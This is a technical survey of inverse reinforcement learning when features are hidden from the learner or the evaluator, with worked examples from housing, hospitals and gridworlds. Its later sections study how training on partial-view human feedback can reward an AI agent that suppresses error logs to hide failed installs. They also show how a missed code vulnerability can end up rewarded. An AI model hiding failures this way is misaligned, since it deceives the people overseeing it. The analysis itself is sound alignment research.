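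*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a computable test. For each action, the matrices I − gamma_1 T_1 and I − gamma_2 T_2 are placed side by side, where I is the identity matrix and T_1 and T_2 hold the transition probabilities for that action. The results for all actions are then stacked. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always the required 35. A grid with 100 states also passed, both when the two environments differed only in how often moves went astray and when they differed only in the discount factor.

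If the equations are nearly dependent, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward, even when the stack has full rank. Errors in the estimated transition probabilities can also make the rank look higher than it is. Rolland and colleagues therefore require the second-smallest singular value of the stack to exceed a threshold proportional to those errors.

### Variables that nobody can influence

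The learner cannot identify some rewards, however many environments it observes. Rolland and colleagues call a variable exogenous if its next value depends only on its current one, and not on the agent's actions or the rest of the state. The weather is an example. If a demonstrator's reward includes a bonus for sunny days, the bonus has no effect on her choices, because none of her policies changes the weather and they all collect the same expected bonus. The same holds for other demonstrators in other climates, so the learner cannot identify the reward up to a constant from any number of experts. The learner may still find out that she values an umbrella more in the rain, because she chooses whether to carry one.

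The missing part of the reward is often harmless. For example, a reward that omits sunshine will fail only where an agent can affect the weather. Rolland and colleagues tested a 400-state grid in which a randomly changing wind pushes the agent. Adding experts from environments with different winds improved identification only up to the fourth expert. The recovered reward was still wrong, but an agent trained on it behaved optimally under new distributions of the wind. They also prove that rewards learned from two environments carry over to a third exactly when observing an expert there would not narrow down the reward any further.

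Restricting the reward to a few features can remove all ambiguity. In a standard model of investment, a firm's state is one of 400 combinations of capital and exogenous productivity. With two environments that differ in how much productivity fluctuates, the rank was 552 instead of the required 799. Rolland and colleagues then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three features: output, capital after depreciation, and investment. For d features, the corresponding matrix has 2|S| + d columns, and if it has full rank, the weights are fully determined, with no free constant. The rank was the full 803 (2 × 400 + 3), and the method recovered the true weights of 1, 1 and −1.

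*Learning True Objectives* (Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues, 2024) obtains similar conditions from a single environment with a fixed number of steps. The demonstrator's policy changes as the end approaches, which provides some of the information that a second discount factor would. The rewards that explain the policy form a flat set, such as a line or a plane, in the space of possible rewards. The reward is identifiable if that set is a line along which rewards differ only by a constant. With features, the learner keeps only the rewards in the set that the features can express. In a 5 by 5 grid, a wall made the rewards along one side impossible to determine. Shehab and colleagues then assumed that the reward depended only on the distances to a burger joint and a charging station, which made the weights on the two distances identifiable for all four placements of the landmarks they tried.

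### A unique answer can be wrong

Rolland and colleagues observe that a smaller set of features makes the reward easier to identify. Removing a feature removes a column from the matrix, and if the columns were independent, the remaining ones still are. But the test uses only the transition probabilities, the discount factors and the assumed features, not the true reward. If the firm's manager also wanted to avoid layoffs, the rank for the three assumed features would still be 803 and the estimate would still be unique, but it would be wrong, as is any weight that the learner in the five-cell world gives to its middle cell.

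A unique estimate can be very wrong if the learner sees only the quietness of flats. Suppose the tenant's weights are again 0.6 on quietness and 0.8 on nearness, she chooses between two flats at a time, and beta is 1. The learner estimates the weight on quietness by dividing the log odds of her choice by the difference in discounted quietness.

| Choice | Log odds for the first flat | Difference in quietness | Estimated weight on quietness |
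|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet or central | −1.8 | 9 | −0.2 |
| Compromise or central | 2.88 | 7.2 | 0.4 |
| Compromise or quiet | 4.68 | −1.8 | −2.6 |

Each estimate is unique and explains its own data perfectly, but two of the three have the wrong sign. From the first choice, the learner infers that the tenant dislikes quiet, because it does not observe that the quiet flat is far from her work. If it pools equal numbers of the first two choices and fits a single weight, the estimate is almost zero. It then predicts that she picks each flat half the time, but she takes the central flat in 86 per cent of the first choices and the compromise in 95 per cent of the second.

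The learner can detect the problem by comparing the estimates. With 100 observations of each of the first two choices, the standard error of the difference between the estimates is about 0.07, so chance cannot plausibly explain a gap of 0.6. Cao and colleagues' second possibility, that no reward explains both policies, is a more general sign of the same problem. In Shehab and colleagues' framework, the set of expressible rewards that explain the policy is empty. An algorithm that only searches for the best fit will still return weights, so the learner has to check how well they fit.

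### When the estimates agree

For a maximum-entropy demonstrator with known beta, a single set of learner weights u can explain several environments if and only if it meets the corrected condition from the five-cell world in each. Comparing those environments then misses the problem because the learner finds no contradiction. The learner also ranks all policies in those environments correctly.

A wrong estimate can go unnoticed until the environment changes. Suppose that in one city, each extra unit of quietness in a flat comes with one unit less of nearness to work. All estimates will then be −0.2, and the learner will predict the tenant's choices perfectly. If she later moves to a city where quiet flats are no farther from work, the learner will recommend the noisiest flat. Observing many environments doesn't help if the hidden feature always varies with the visible ones in the same proportion.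 The learner needs environments where that proportion differs, but these are hard to look for without knowing what the hidden feature is.

The problem is harder to detect when the demonstrator never errs, because her choices provide only inequalities. The learner that sees only the sum of quietness and nearness predicts that the tenant will be indifferent between the quiet and central flats. Even if she always picks the central flat, that does not contradict the prediction, because an optimal agent may break ties in any way. If she sometimes errs, the log odds of −1.8 will contradict it.

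The estimates may also disagree for other reasons. The tenant may choose more carefully in one city than in another, which changes beta and rescales the estimates, or she may have changed her mind. A difference in beta could explain estimates of 0.2 and 0.4, but not −0.2 and 0.4, because beta is never negative. The second pair must have another cause, but we can't conclude from the estimates alone that a feature is missing.

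### A teacher who adds features

A teacher who knows which features the learner is missing can provide them. Haug and colleagues propose an algorithm, TRGREEDY, in which the teacher gives the learner one new feature per round. Each feature f adds a row to the view matrix A, as when an engineer installs another sensor in a car. The teacher picks the feature that most reduces the teaching risk, rho, which is the length of the part of w that the learner cannot express. The learner then tries again to match the teacher's policy, using its enlarged view.

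The best feature f to add is the one whose hidden part, meaning its component in the kernel of A, lies closest to the line through the hidden part of w. Adding f as a new row of A removes the direction of its hidden part from the kernel, and the teaching risk falls from rho to rho × |sin theta|, where theta is the angle between the hidden parts of f and w. When each candidate is a single hidden feature, the teacher picks the one with the largest weight in absolute value. Supplying f = w would reduce the risk to zero at once, but it would amount to telling the learner the reward. Haug and colleagues rule this out by limiting the teacher to a fixed list of features, since sensors are costly and a human learner needs features that she can understand.

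They compared TRGREEDY with choosing the next feature at random and with PERFGREEDY, which simulates the learner's training with each remaining candidate and picks the one that leads to the best performance. They ran 100 experiments in random grids of the same size as in their test of teaching risk, with a discount factor of 0.9 and 70 randomly selected candidate features. TRGREEDY performed significantly better than random choice. PERFGREEDY did slightly better still, but it took far longer to run and requires the teacher to know the learner's algorithm. If she simulates a different algorithm, the real learner may settle on a policy that it can't distinguish from the simulated one but that is worth much less.

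The geometry predicts this advantage over random choice. If w points in a random direction and the learner starts with few features, an average candidate removes about 1 per cent of rho², while the best of 70 removes roughly 7 per cent. The gain should be larger when a few features matter most. A smaller test used 25 macrocells, including a few with high rewards and a few obstacles with large penalties, and TRGREEDY usually began with one of these.

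Because TRGREEDY relies on teaching risk, it also ignores what the environment allows. In the five-cell world, suppose the learner starts with the middle-cell sensor and the teacher can add sensors for single cells. The two end cells have the largest weights, so she first adds one of them, say cell 5, and rho falls from 1 to 0.77. She then adds cell 1, and rho falls to 0.45. But the sensor on cell 1 is useless, because the discounted visits to the odd cells have a fixed sum and the learner could already work out the visits to cell 1. A sensor on cell 4 would have lowered rho only to 0.71, but it would have let the learner rank every policy correctly. A teacher using the corrected risk, which counts only attainable differences, would have chosen cell 4 or cell 2.

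The main objection to TRGREEDY is that the teacher must already know w, as well as A and the environment. Someone who could write down her reward weights would have little need for inverse reinforcement learning. The assumption makes more sense in the application Haug and colleagues hope for, where a computer stores expert knowledge as a reward function and teaches it to people. A driver teaching a car might know which features matter most to her without knowing their weights. That could be enough if each sensor measures one feature, but she would still need to know what the car already senses.

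Without such a teacher, the learner could try candidate features until its estimates agree. If the learner that sees only quietness adds nearness, the first two choices in the table give two equations whose solution is again the tenant's true weights. But two equations in two unknowns almost always have a solution, so adding sunlight or floor area would probably make the estimates agree as well. The third choice in the table doesn't help the learner choose among these features, since its log odds and feature differences follow from those of the first two. To tell nearness from floor area, the learner would have to see how the tenant responds to a fourth flat.

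## Hospital records that omit what the clinician saw

Researchers apply inverse reinforcement learning to treatment records to infer what clinicians are trying to achieve. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a missing feature leads to the wrong conclusion. Treatment A is best for patients with low blood pressure, a quarter of the total, and Treatment B is best for the rest. The doctors always choose correctly, but the data set omits blood pressure, so the patients look alike and three quarters of them receive B. A standard learner infers that B is the better treatment and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes.

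Under the maximum-entropy model with beta = 1, the learner assigns B a reward that is log 3 (about 1.1) higher than A's. These rewards reproduce the observed frequencies exactly, so checking the fit would not reveal a problem. But a system that maximises the inferred reward would give B to everyone, including the patients who need A. More generally, Steinhardt and Evans note in an essay on misspecified inverse reinforcement learning that an optimal plan can look irrational if the demonstrator has more information than the learner assumes.

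With one decision per patient, the data fit both explanations equally well. Repeated decisions can help separate them. Suppose the doctors treat each patient ten times while the patient's blood pressure stays the same. If they chose A by mistake, independently each time with probability 0.25, about one patient in a million would receive it all ten times. If a quarter of the patients receive A every time, the cause must be something about those patients or their doctors.

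### How hidden features bias the visible weights

To see what a learner infers when features are missing, suppose first that it could observe rewards as well as readings. The features have mean zero and covariance matrix Sigma, and the learner picks the weights u that best predict the reward. Its mean squared error is

E[(w · phi − u · A phi)²] = (w − Aᵀu)ᵀ Sigma (w − Aᵀu).

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives A Sigma Aᵀ u = A Sigma w, so

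u = (A Sigma Aᵀ)⁻¹ A Sigma w.

For a subset view, this simplifies to

u = w_visible + Sigma_vv⁻¹ Sigma_vh w_hidden,

where Sigma_vv holds the covariances among the visible features and Sigma_vh those between visible and hidden ones. Each visible feature keeps its own weight and gains a share of every hidden weight. The share is the coefficient that the visible feature would have in a regression that predicts the hidden feature from all the visible ones. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, and more data does not reduce it.

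Suppose a nurse decides which of two patients to see first based only on who is in more pain. The data contain heart rates but not pain levels. Both features have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. With heart rate as the first feature, the nurse's reward weights are w = (0, 1). The learner gives heart rate a weight of 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, although the nurse ignores it.

In this ward the error does little harm. If the features are normally distributed, the patient with the faster heart is in more pain in 80 per cent of pairs. But in a second ward, the patients in most pain take a drug that slows the heart, and the correlation between heart rate and pain is −0.8. There the learner ranks the patient in less pain first in 80 per cent of pairs. Its mean squared error rises from 0.36 to 2.92, compared with 1 for a learner that gives heart rate no weight.

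A learner that sees a mixture of the two features may do better. The table shows the weight it learns in the first ward and how often it then agrees with the nurse in each ward.

| What the learner sees | Learned weight | Agreement, first ward | Agreement, second ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 0.8 | 80% | 20% |
| Heart rate + pain | 0.5 | 90% | 60% |
| 2 × heart rate + pain | 0.32 | 86% | 35% |

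Every such mixture also gives some weight to heart rate, and would do so even if the features were uncorrelated. But because each mixture includes pain, the reversal does less damage than it does to the learner that sees only heart rate. If that learner were retrained in the second ward, its weight on heart rate would be −0.8, and the difference between the weights learned in the two wards would reveal the problem.

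### When the learner sees choices instead of rewards

A hidden feature that is uncorrelated with the visible ones leaves their estimated weights unchanged in least squares, but not in a choice model. Suppose a visible feature with a true weight of 1 favours the first of two options by 1, and a hidden feature adds or subtracts 2 with equal probability. With beta = 1, the demonstrator picks the first option with probability 0.95 or 0.27, depending on the hidden feature, and 0.61 on average. The log odds for that average are 0.45, so the learner estimates a weight of 0.45 instead of 1. If the visible difference is 2, the estimate is 0.53, so no single weight fits both cases.

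The hidden feature makes the demonstrator look less consistent than she is, which shrinks the learned weights. When all the features are jointly normal, every visible weight shrinks by the same factor, so u keeps the direction given by the least-squares formula. For the nurse, the weight on heart rate falls from 0.8 to about 0.7.

The relevant covariance is now Sigma, the covariance of the features across the options in each choice. A maximum-entropy learner chooses its weights u so that its average readings match the demonstrator's. For a single choice with weak preferences, the demonstrator's weights w shift the average features by Sigma w, so matching the readings again gives A Sigma Aᵀ u = A Sigma w. The nurse chooses between patients, so correlations across patients mislead the learner. When a doctor chooses a treatment for one patient, the correlations that matter are between effects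 across the available treatments.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of hidden features in a simulated robot that feeds a person with a spoon. Their learner received pairs of trajectories, each labelled with which one was better under the true reward. It fitted a neural network with the same choice formula, and a second program then trained the robot on the inferred reward. The robot succeeded in 97 per cent of attempts when the learner could observe all the features that affect the reward, but in 4 per cent when the learner could not observe the food. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way.

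A robot trained on the true reward succeeded in 99 per cent of attempts with the same limited view, so the robot did not need to observe the food, and the failure came from the inferred reward. As the formula predicts for correlated features, the learner gave too much weight to one component of the distance between spoon and mouth, which was visible and relevant. It also gave weight to a joint angle and two components of the robot's action, none of which affects the true reward.

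Accurate predictions don't rule out errors of this kind. In another version of the feeding task, the learner could observe everything relevant, and its reward correctly predicted 97.6 per cent of unseen preferences, but the robot trained on that reward succeeded in only 60 per cent of attempts. In most of the training trajectories, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the learner rewarded moving it further back, even past the head. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes a similar risk for language models, whose reward models can learn to reward the length of a response.

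### Measuring how much could be missing

Benac and colleagues ask how much information would have to be missing from the records for the clinicians' decisions to look optimal. Their method, minimum-perturbation inverse reinforcement learning, gives each episode n, such as one patient's stay, its own set of numbers z_n, which represent everything relevant that the records omit. These numbers stay fixed during the episode, but they can represent information that changes, because their effect depends on the recorded state.

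The size of z_n would mean nothing if the learner could also choose how strongly z_n affects the reward, since it could halve the one and double the other. Benac and colleagues therefore fix the form of the effect:

reward_n(x, a) = base(x, a) + Σ_j exp(−|x − c_j|²/(2 sigma²)) z_n[j, a].

Here x is the recorded state, a is the action, and base is a neural network representing the reward that all episodes share. Each c_j is a point in the space of recorded states, and sigma sets how far its influence reaches. Near c_j, the coefficient z_n[j, a] raises or lowers the reward for action a in episode n only. Clustering the recorded states gives the initial points.

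Training has two phases:

1. The learner sets every z_n to zero and fits the base reward, along with a second network that estimates the value of each action. It tries to make the recorded actions probable while keeping the values consistent with the rewards and the recorded next states. This is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning without a model of the transitions.
2. The learner freezes the base reward and adjusts the coefficients, the points c_j and the value network. It pays a penalty for the size of each z_n, once per episode rather than once per decision. Another penalty keeps the values for z_n = 0 close to those from phase 1, so that the value network cannot explain the remaining actions by itself.

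Summing the absolute coefficients for each episode and averaging over episodes then gives a measure of how much could be missing. The table compares this average with the percentage of actions that the learner matches before and after phase 2. For the navigation tasks, the percentage includes only actions in the regions where the hidden information matters.

| Data and what the learner sees | Matched, phase 1 | Matched, phase 2 | Average size of z |
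|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one decision | 67.9 | 99.6 | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two linked decisions | 59.6 | 98.4 | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two independent decisions | 59.4 | 97.1 | 2.7 |
| Cancer, all but one tissue measure | 93.7 | 97.7 | 0.54 |
| Cancer, two tissue measures and time | 91.7 | 97.2 | 0.91 |
| Cancer, time only | 87.9 | 96.3 | 1.65 |
| Intensive care, all recorded features | 63.2 | 89.4 | 5.63 |
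| Intensive care, time and weak predictors | 55.2 | 90.7 | 13.56 |
| Intensive care, time only | 54.8 | 90.2 | 13.66 |

In the first navigation task, an agent moves up to a central square and then turns left or right, depending on a hidden variable with two values. The second task adds another turn that depends on the same variable, and in the third task the added turn depends on a separate, independent variable. The learner sees only the agent's position. The size of z is about the same in the first two tasks and more than doubles in the third. The episodes also fall into two groups by their coefficients in the first two tasks and four in the third, which matches the number of possible combinations of hidden values.

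The cancer simulator models a slow-growing brain tumour, with a decision about chemotherapy in each of 30 months. Benac and colleagues generated 500 treatment histories and hid different features from the learner. z grew as they hid more features. When time was the only visible feature, the learner placed large perturbations around months 3, 9 and 22, where the phase 1 reward predicted treatment poorly.

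The intensive-care data cover 1,684 stays by patients with low blood pressure at a Boston hospital, with about 100,000 hourly decisions. Clinicians could give intravenous fluid, a drug that raises blood pressure, both or neither. Adding weakly predictive features to the time step barely changed the size of z, while adding all 14 clinical variables reduced it by more than half. This suggests that the size of z depends on the relevance of the visible features, not just their number.

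The increase in matched actions is weaker evidence. In the intensive-care test, the learner has 30 points and four possible actions, so each stay has 120 adjustable coefficients, about twice its number of decisions. The penalty limits these coefficients, but the learner still fits them to the same actions it is scored on. Phase 2 could probably raise the score just by fitting noise in the clinicians' choices. The comparison of sizes is more informative because it keeps the decisions and the number of coefficients the same. But Benac and colleagues used one set of demonstrations per experiment and report no error bars, so it is unclear how much the sizes would vary.

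Sizes from different data sets are not comparable either, because they depend on the scale of the rewards, the number of points c_j and the length of the episodes. The values for time alone, 13.66 in intensive care and 1.65 in the simulator, do not mean that the hospital records lack eight times as much information.

### What the perturbations cannot recover

The method does not reconstruct the missing values, and Benac and colleagues do not claim it does. In the example with two treatments, it could separate patients who receive A from those who receive B, but it couldn't identify blood pressure as the reason. The groups might equally reflect age, or two doctors with different habits.

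The measure also depends on the assumption that clinicians act near-optimally. If a tired doctor makes a mistake, the method treats it as a sign of missing information. Penalising z_n once per episode makes the penalty smaller for a persistent difference between patients than for a series of unrelated mistakes, but it is just as small for a doctor's persistent bad habit as for a real medical reason. Someone who trusts the records more than the doctors could interpret the same numbers as a measure of the doctors' errors. In the intensive-care data, even the learner given every recorded feature needed perturbations of 5.63, which could reflect unrecorded bedside observations, differences in practice or mistakes.

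A small perturbation doesn't show that the inferred reward is right. Phase 1 estimates the base reward before the method tests for missing information, so the base reward absorbs any bias from correlated features, and phase 2 leaves it unchanged. For the nurse, a correlation of 0.8 between pain and heart rate leaves 36 per cent of the variation in pain for the perturbations to explain. As the correlation approaches 1, z shrinks towards zero and the false weight on heart rate grows towards 1. The method therefore measures only the information that the visible features cannot replace in this data set, and it can miss a feature whose absence will matter once the correlations change.

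### A key, a chest and a missing memory

Some missing features record what the demonstrator has already done. *Data for IRL*, a research summary about learning human values from behaviour, describes a gridworld where an agent fetches a key from one corner and opens a chest in another. The learner observes the agent's position but not whether it has the key. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning assigned reward to places along the path and failed to capture the connection between the key and the chest. A variant, maximum causal entropy, did much better in this grid but does not solve missing features in general.

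A row of five cells illustrates the problem. The demonstrator starts in cell 3, the key is in cell 1, and the chest is in cell 5, where the episode ends. She walks 3, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, moving left on her first visit to cells 2 and 3 and right on her second. To a learner that sees only her position, she appears to choose at random in those two cells.

Suppose the learner exactly matches the average number of visits to each cell, without discounting. The only policy without memory that does this moves left or right with equal probability in cells 2 and 3 and always moves right in cell 4. It reaches the key before the chest only a third of the time, and otherwise arrives at a locked chest.

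Planning with the inferred reward makes the result worse. Under the maximum-entropy model with beta = 1, a reward based on position can come arbitrarily close to producing this policy, but only if the key's cell has a value 0.69 higher than the middle cell and the round trip from the middle to the key carries a total penalty of 2.08. With a smaller penalty, the random policy would make that trip more often. An optimal planner avoids the penalty by walking straight to the chest, which it never opens.

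The missing key also distorts the learner's model of what actions do. Let h be the hidden feature and x the visible state. A learner that estimates transition probabilities from the demonstrations obtains

P(x' | x, a) = Σ_h P(h | x, a) P(x' | x, h, a).

The first factor depends on how the demonstrator behaves. She always has the key when she reaches the chest, so the learner concludes that the chest opens for anyone who gets there. This holds only for policies that, like hers, collect the key first. In the earlier sections, a hidden feature could make the learner misjudge what an outcome was worth, but here it also makes the learner predict the wrong outcome.

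Hospital records can cause the same problem. Suppose the right treatment succeeds in 90 per cent of cases and the wrong one in 50 per cent. Because the doctors always choose correctly, A and B each succeed in 90 per cent of the recorded cases. A learner that ignores blood pressure would predict a 90 per cent success rate if everyone received B, but the true rate would be 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 50 = 80 per cent. If everyone received A, the true rate would be 60 per cent. Minimum-perturbation inverse reinforcement learning does not correct this error, because its coefficients change only the reward. If the missing information affects how a patient responds to a treatment, the method can represent it only as a difference in what the clinician wanted.

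### Recovering the memory from the path

A learner that logs every position can work out whether the agent has the key by checking whether the agent has visited cell 1. The learner loses this information if it assumes that the current position is the complete state. Unrecorded blood pressure is harder to recover, because a longer history helps only if it contains something that depends on blood pressure.

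In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) add the missing memory with a reward machine, a small automaton whose nodes represent stages of a task. The reward depends on both the current node and what the agent encounters. In one example, an agent patrols four rooms in a fixed order, so where it should go next depends on which room it visited last. The demonstrator's policy and reward depend on position and node together, as they would on an ordinary state.

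The learner infers the nodes from cases where the demonstrator acts differently in the same place after different histories, because those histories must lead to different nodes. In the row of cells, she moves left from cell 3 at the start and right after visiting the key, so the machine needs at least two nodes. A logic solver then finds the smallest machine that separates all such pairs of histories. The 2025 method assumes the learner knows which events can change the node. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) drops this assumption and infers the events from the sequence of states. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) also adds histories to the demonstrations, but searches for the most probable machine.

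In the 2026 version, histories of length |S| × u² are enough for the learner to recover a machine that produces the same behaviour as the true one, where |S| is the number of visible states and u is an upper limit on the number of nodes. For five cells and two nodes, that length is 20 cells. Almost 11,000 paths of that length start in the middle cell and never reach the chest, where the episode would end, but two short paths are enough to show that a second node is needed. The theorem assumes that the learner knows the demonstrator's action probabilities after every such history. With a limited number of demonstrations, the learner would have to estimate them.

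The method also requires a known model of how the agent moves between visible states, and these movements must not depend on the hidden node. The chest satisfies this condition if opening it only gives a reward, because the key does not change how the agent moves. If the key opened a door between cells 3 and 4, the step right from cell 3 would fail without the key and succeed with it. The learner would then have to include the memory in its model of the dynamics as well as in the reward.

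## What follows for inferring human values

Steinhardt and Evans note that some researchers, most notably Stuart Russell, have proposed inverse reinforcement learning as a way for AI systems to learn human values. In the linear setting, w then represents a person's values, with one weight for each thing she cares about. The part of w in the kernel of A does not appear directly in the learner's estimate, but it can lead the learner to put weight on the wrong features, as it did for the nurse, or make the person's choices look noisier.

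### Fit to behaviour tests only the choices people had

Suppose an AI assistant learns to plan a manager's week by watching her do it. Her weights are 0.6 on time saved and 0.8 on her colleagues' privacy, but the assistant has no feature for privacy. She can open only her own messages, so none of her plans affects anyone's privacy, and a weight on time alone explains all her choices. The assistant, however, can open the whole company's mail. If reading it would save one unit of time and reduce privacy by three units, the assistant would calculate a gain of 0.6, but the manager's own weights give 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = −1.8.

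The manager's behaviour tests the recovery condition only for differences between policies that she could follow, but the assistant needs the condition to hold for its own, larger set of policies. As when the tenant moved to another city, even a perfect fit does not show whether the condition holds in the directions that a more capable system adds.

If the assistant had a privacy feature, the manager's choices would still not determine the weight on it, but the assistant could work out that the weight is undetermined. Without the feature, it behaves as if the weight were zero and will give up any amount of privacy for any saving of time. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a general result of this kind by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020). Under certain assumptions, optimising a reward that depends on only some of the relevant features can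 lead to a policy that is arbitrarily bad under the true reward.

A wrong reward may fit the data almost as well as the right one, even when the data contain evidence against it. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her actions correctly 99 per cent of the time. A model that includes the goal can do better, but a few small errors about how she pursues it would bring its accuracy below 99 per cent. A learner that selects the model with the best predictions would then infer the wrong values.

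### Missing concepts or entangled ones

Whether a subset or a mixture better models a real learner depends on where the learner's features come from. If engineers write the feature list or choose the sensors, they leave some things out entirely, so a subset describes the result well. A trained neural network can also leave things out, because training does little to make it represent something that rarely appears in its data or does not help its predictions.

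The case for mixtures is that a network trained on a large amount of human writing has probably been exposed to most of the things people say they care about. If it stores these concepts in superposition, they are present but hard to separate.

The two models can also be combined. Suppose 100 features matter to people, but a network never learned a random ten of them and represents the other 90 as 50 random mixtures. On average, the missing features account for 0.1 of the squared length of w. Of the remaining 0.9, 40/90 lies in the kernel of the mixtures, which adds 0.4. A linear reward therefore loses 0.5 of the squared length on average, the same as with 50 random mixtures of all 100 features. If only a few features are active at a time, sparse recovery could recover the 0.4, but the 0.1 would remain lost unless other readings carried the same information.

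For modern AI systems, this combination seems more realistic than either view alone. The random draws are its weakest part, because designers usually include what they already know is important. The concepts they miss are therefore likely to be ones that nobody thought of or that are hard to measure. No one seems to have published a measurement of how much of what people value a trained network misses and how much it merely entangles.

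### When the person judging sees only part of the situation

So far, the learner has had the limited view, but people who train AI systems may not see everything either. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, evaluators compare pairs of an AI system's outputs or actions, the learner infers a reward from their choices, and the system trains on that reward. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens when the evaluators see only part of what the system did.

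In one of their examples, an AI agent installs software and the evaluator sees only a log. The agent can add a command that suppresses error messages, so an empty log may mean that the agent made no attempt or that it failed and hid the failure. The table uses invented values and assumes that an evaluator who sees an empty log considers a hidden failure 20 per cent likely.

| Outcome | Log | True value | Value as judged |
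|---|---|---|---|
| Success | success message | 7 | 7 |
| Open failure | error message | −5 | −5 |
| Hidden failure | empty | −6 | −1.2 |
| No attempt | empty | 0 | −1.2 |

If half of all attempts succeed, an agent that leaves errors visible achieves an average of 1, and the evaluator judges it correctly. An agent that hides errors achieves 0.5, but she judges it to be worth 2.9. A learner that treats her judgements as accurate will train the agent to hide errors, even if she is fairly suspicious, as long as she puts the chance of a hidden failure below 83 per cent.

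Lang and colleagues assume that evaluators choose noisily, as in the maximum-entropy model, but according to the value they expect given what they saw. The probability of preferring observation o to o' is

1/(1 + exp(−beta [(B G)(o) − (B G)(o')])).

Here G lists the return, or total discounted reward, of every possible trajectory. Each row of the matrix B gives the probabilities the evaluator assigns to the trajectories after one observation, so (B G)(o) is the return she expects after seeing o.

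Lang and colleagues prove that if standard training leads to a suboptimal policy, and the best policy would not have looked best to the evaluators, then the trained policy has at least one of two faults. It may make evaluators overestimate it more than they would overestimate the best policy, which the paper calls deceptive inflation. Or it may make them underestimate it less, but in a way that lowers its true value, which the paper calls overjustification. For example, an agent might fill the log with detail the user doesn't want to prove that an installation worked. The proof needs only the identity that a policy's judged value minus its true value equals its average overestimation minus its average underestimation. Since the trained policy looks better than the best one but is worse, this difference must be larger for it, so either the overestimation is higher or the underestimation is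 lower.

### What the comparisons leave open

A learner that knows B can correct for the evaluator's limited view, but only in part. Lang and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons are consistent with a return function G̃ exactly when

G̃ = G + G' + c, with G' in ker B ∩ im Γ.

The number c is a constant. The kernel of B contains the changes in return that leave all the evaluator's expectations the same. The matrix Γ turns a reward for each state into a return for each trajectory, so im Γ contains the return functions that some reward can produce.

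In the example, the evaluator's judgement of an empty log depends only on 0.2 times the value of a hidden failure plus 0.8 times the value of no attempt. Raising the first value by 4 and lowering the second by 1 leaves this sum unchanged. A reward can produce this change because each outcome has its own final state. Under the new values, a hidden failure is worth −2 and hiding errors is worth 2.5 on average, while leaving them visible is worth 1. The learner cannot rule out this reward, even with a perfect model of the evaluator.

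The kernels of A and B have similar roles, but the kernel of A contains differences between states that the learner does not see, while the kernel of B contains changes in value that the evaluator's choices do not reflect. When a demonstrator and a learner both see everything, a change in w that no choice can reveal also has no effect on which policy is best in that environment. When an evaluator sees only part of what happens, a change in w that no comparison reveals can alter the best policy even in the environment where she made the comparisons. This is because her choices depend on what she believes the agent did, and the agent's real effects can differ without changing those beliefs. In this model the learner already sees the full state, so the missing information is absent from the evaluator's choices, and better features would not recover it.

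The theorem is about comparisons and does not apply directly to demonstrations. Comparisons can include outcomes that no person would produce, and comparisons would determine all returns up to a constant if the evaluators saw everything. But an evaluator has to infer what the agent did, whereas a demonstrator usually knows what she did.

Lang and colleagues tested four versions of their installation examples with a simulated evaluator. The standard learner chose a suboptimal action in all four. A learner given the evaluator's beliefs chose the best action in three, though they attribute one of these successes to luck, because the theory predicts ambiguity there too. In the fourth, it still hid errors. They also prove that, if no ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. But they acknowledge that real evaluators of complex systems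 do not hold probabilities for every possible trajectory.

### Modelling what evaluators believe

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces these probabilities with beliefs about features. Each trajectory has a vector of true feature strengths, and its value is w · features. The evaluator forms a vector of beliefs about these strengths, and her rating is w · beliefs. The theory assumes that she can state this rating as a number. Changing the weights by v does not affect her ratings if v is perpendicular to all her belief vectors, but it changes the value of any trajectory for which v · features is non-zero. If the feature vectors of all possible trajectories lie in the span of her belief vectors, her ratings determine every trajectory's value.

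In one example, the features of a piece of code are vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The evaluator rates four pieces of code and does not notice that one contains a vulnerability. The entry for vulnerabilities is zero in all her belief vectors, so her ratings are consistent with any weight on vulnerabilities, including a positive one that would reward them. Adding a fifth piece of code whose vulnerability she does notice removes the ambiguity, even though she still misses the first one.

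This correction requires knowing which vulnerability she missed. Suppose the learner instead assumes that she notices every vulnerability and that her other beliefs are correct. It then has two pieces of code with the same features but different ratings, and a least-squares fit gives vulnerabilities half their true weight.

Since nobody can specify an evaluator's beliefs exactly, Lang and Forré introduce a weaker requirement called covering. A belief model covers the true one if, for any weights the evaluator might have, it contains weights that produce the same values for all trajectories and the same ratings for all observations. If the ratings also determine the values under the covering model, the learner can use that model in place of the true one. A sufficient condition for covering is that one linear map converts both the model's features into the evaluator's features and the model's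 version of her beliefs into her actual beliefs.

This condition again depends on the kernel of A. Suppose the model's features are A times the evaluator's. A linear map can undo A only if the kernel contains no non-zero vector in the span of the possible feature vectors. The sufficient condition therefore allows the model to have extra features, but not to lack any of the evaluator's. It also excludes mixtures that only a non-linear decoder could separate, however sparse the features are.

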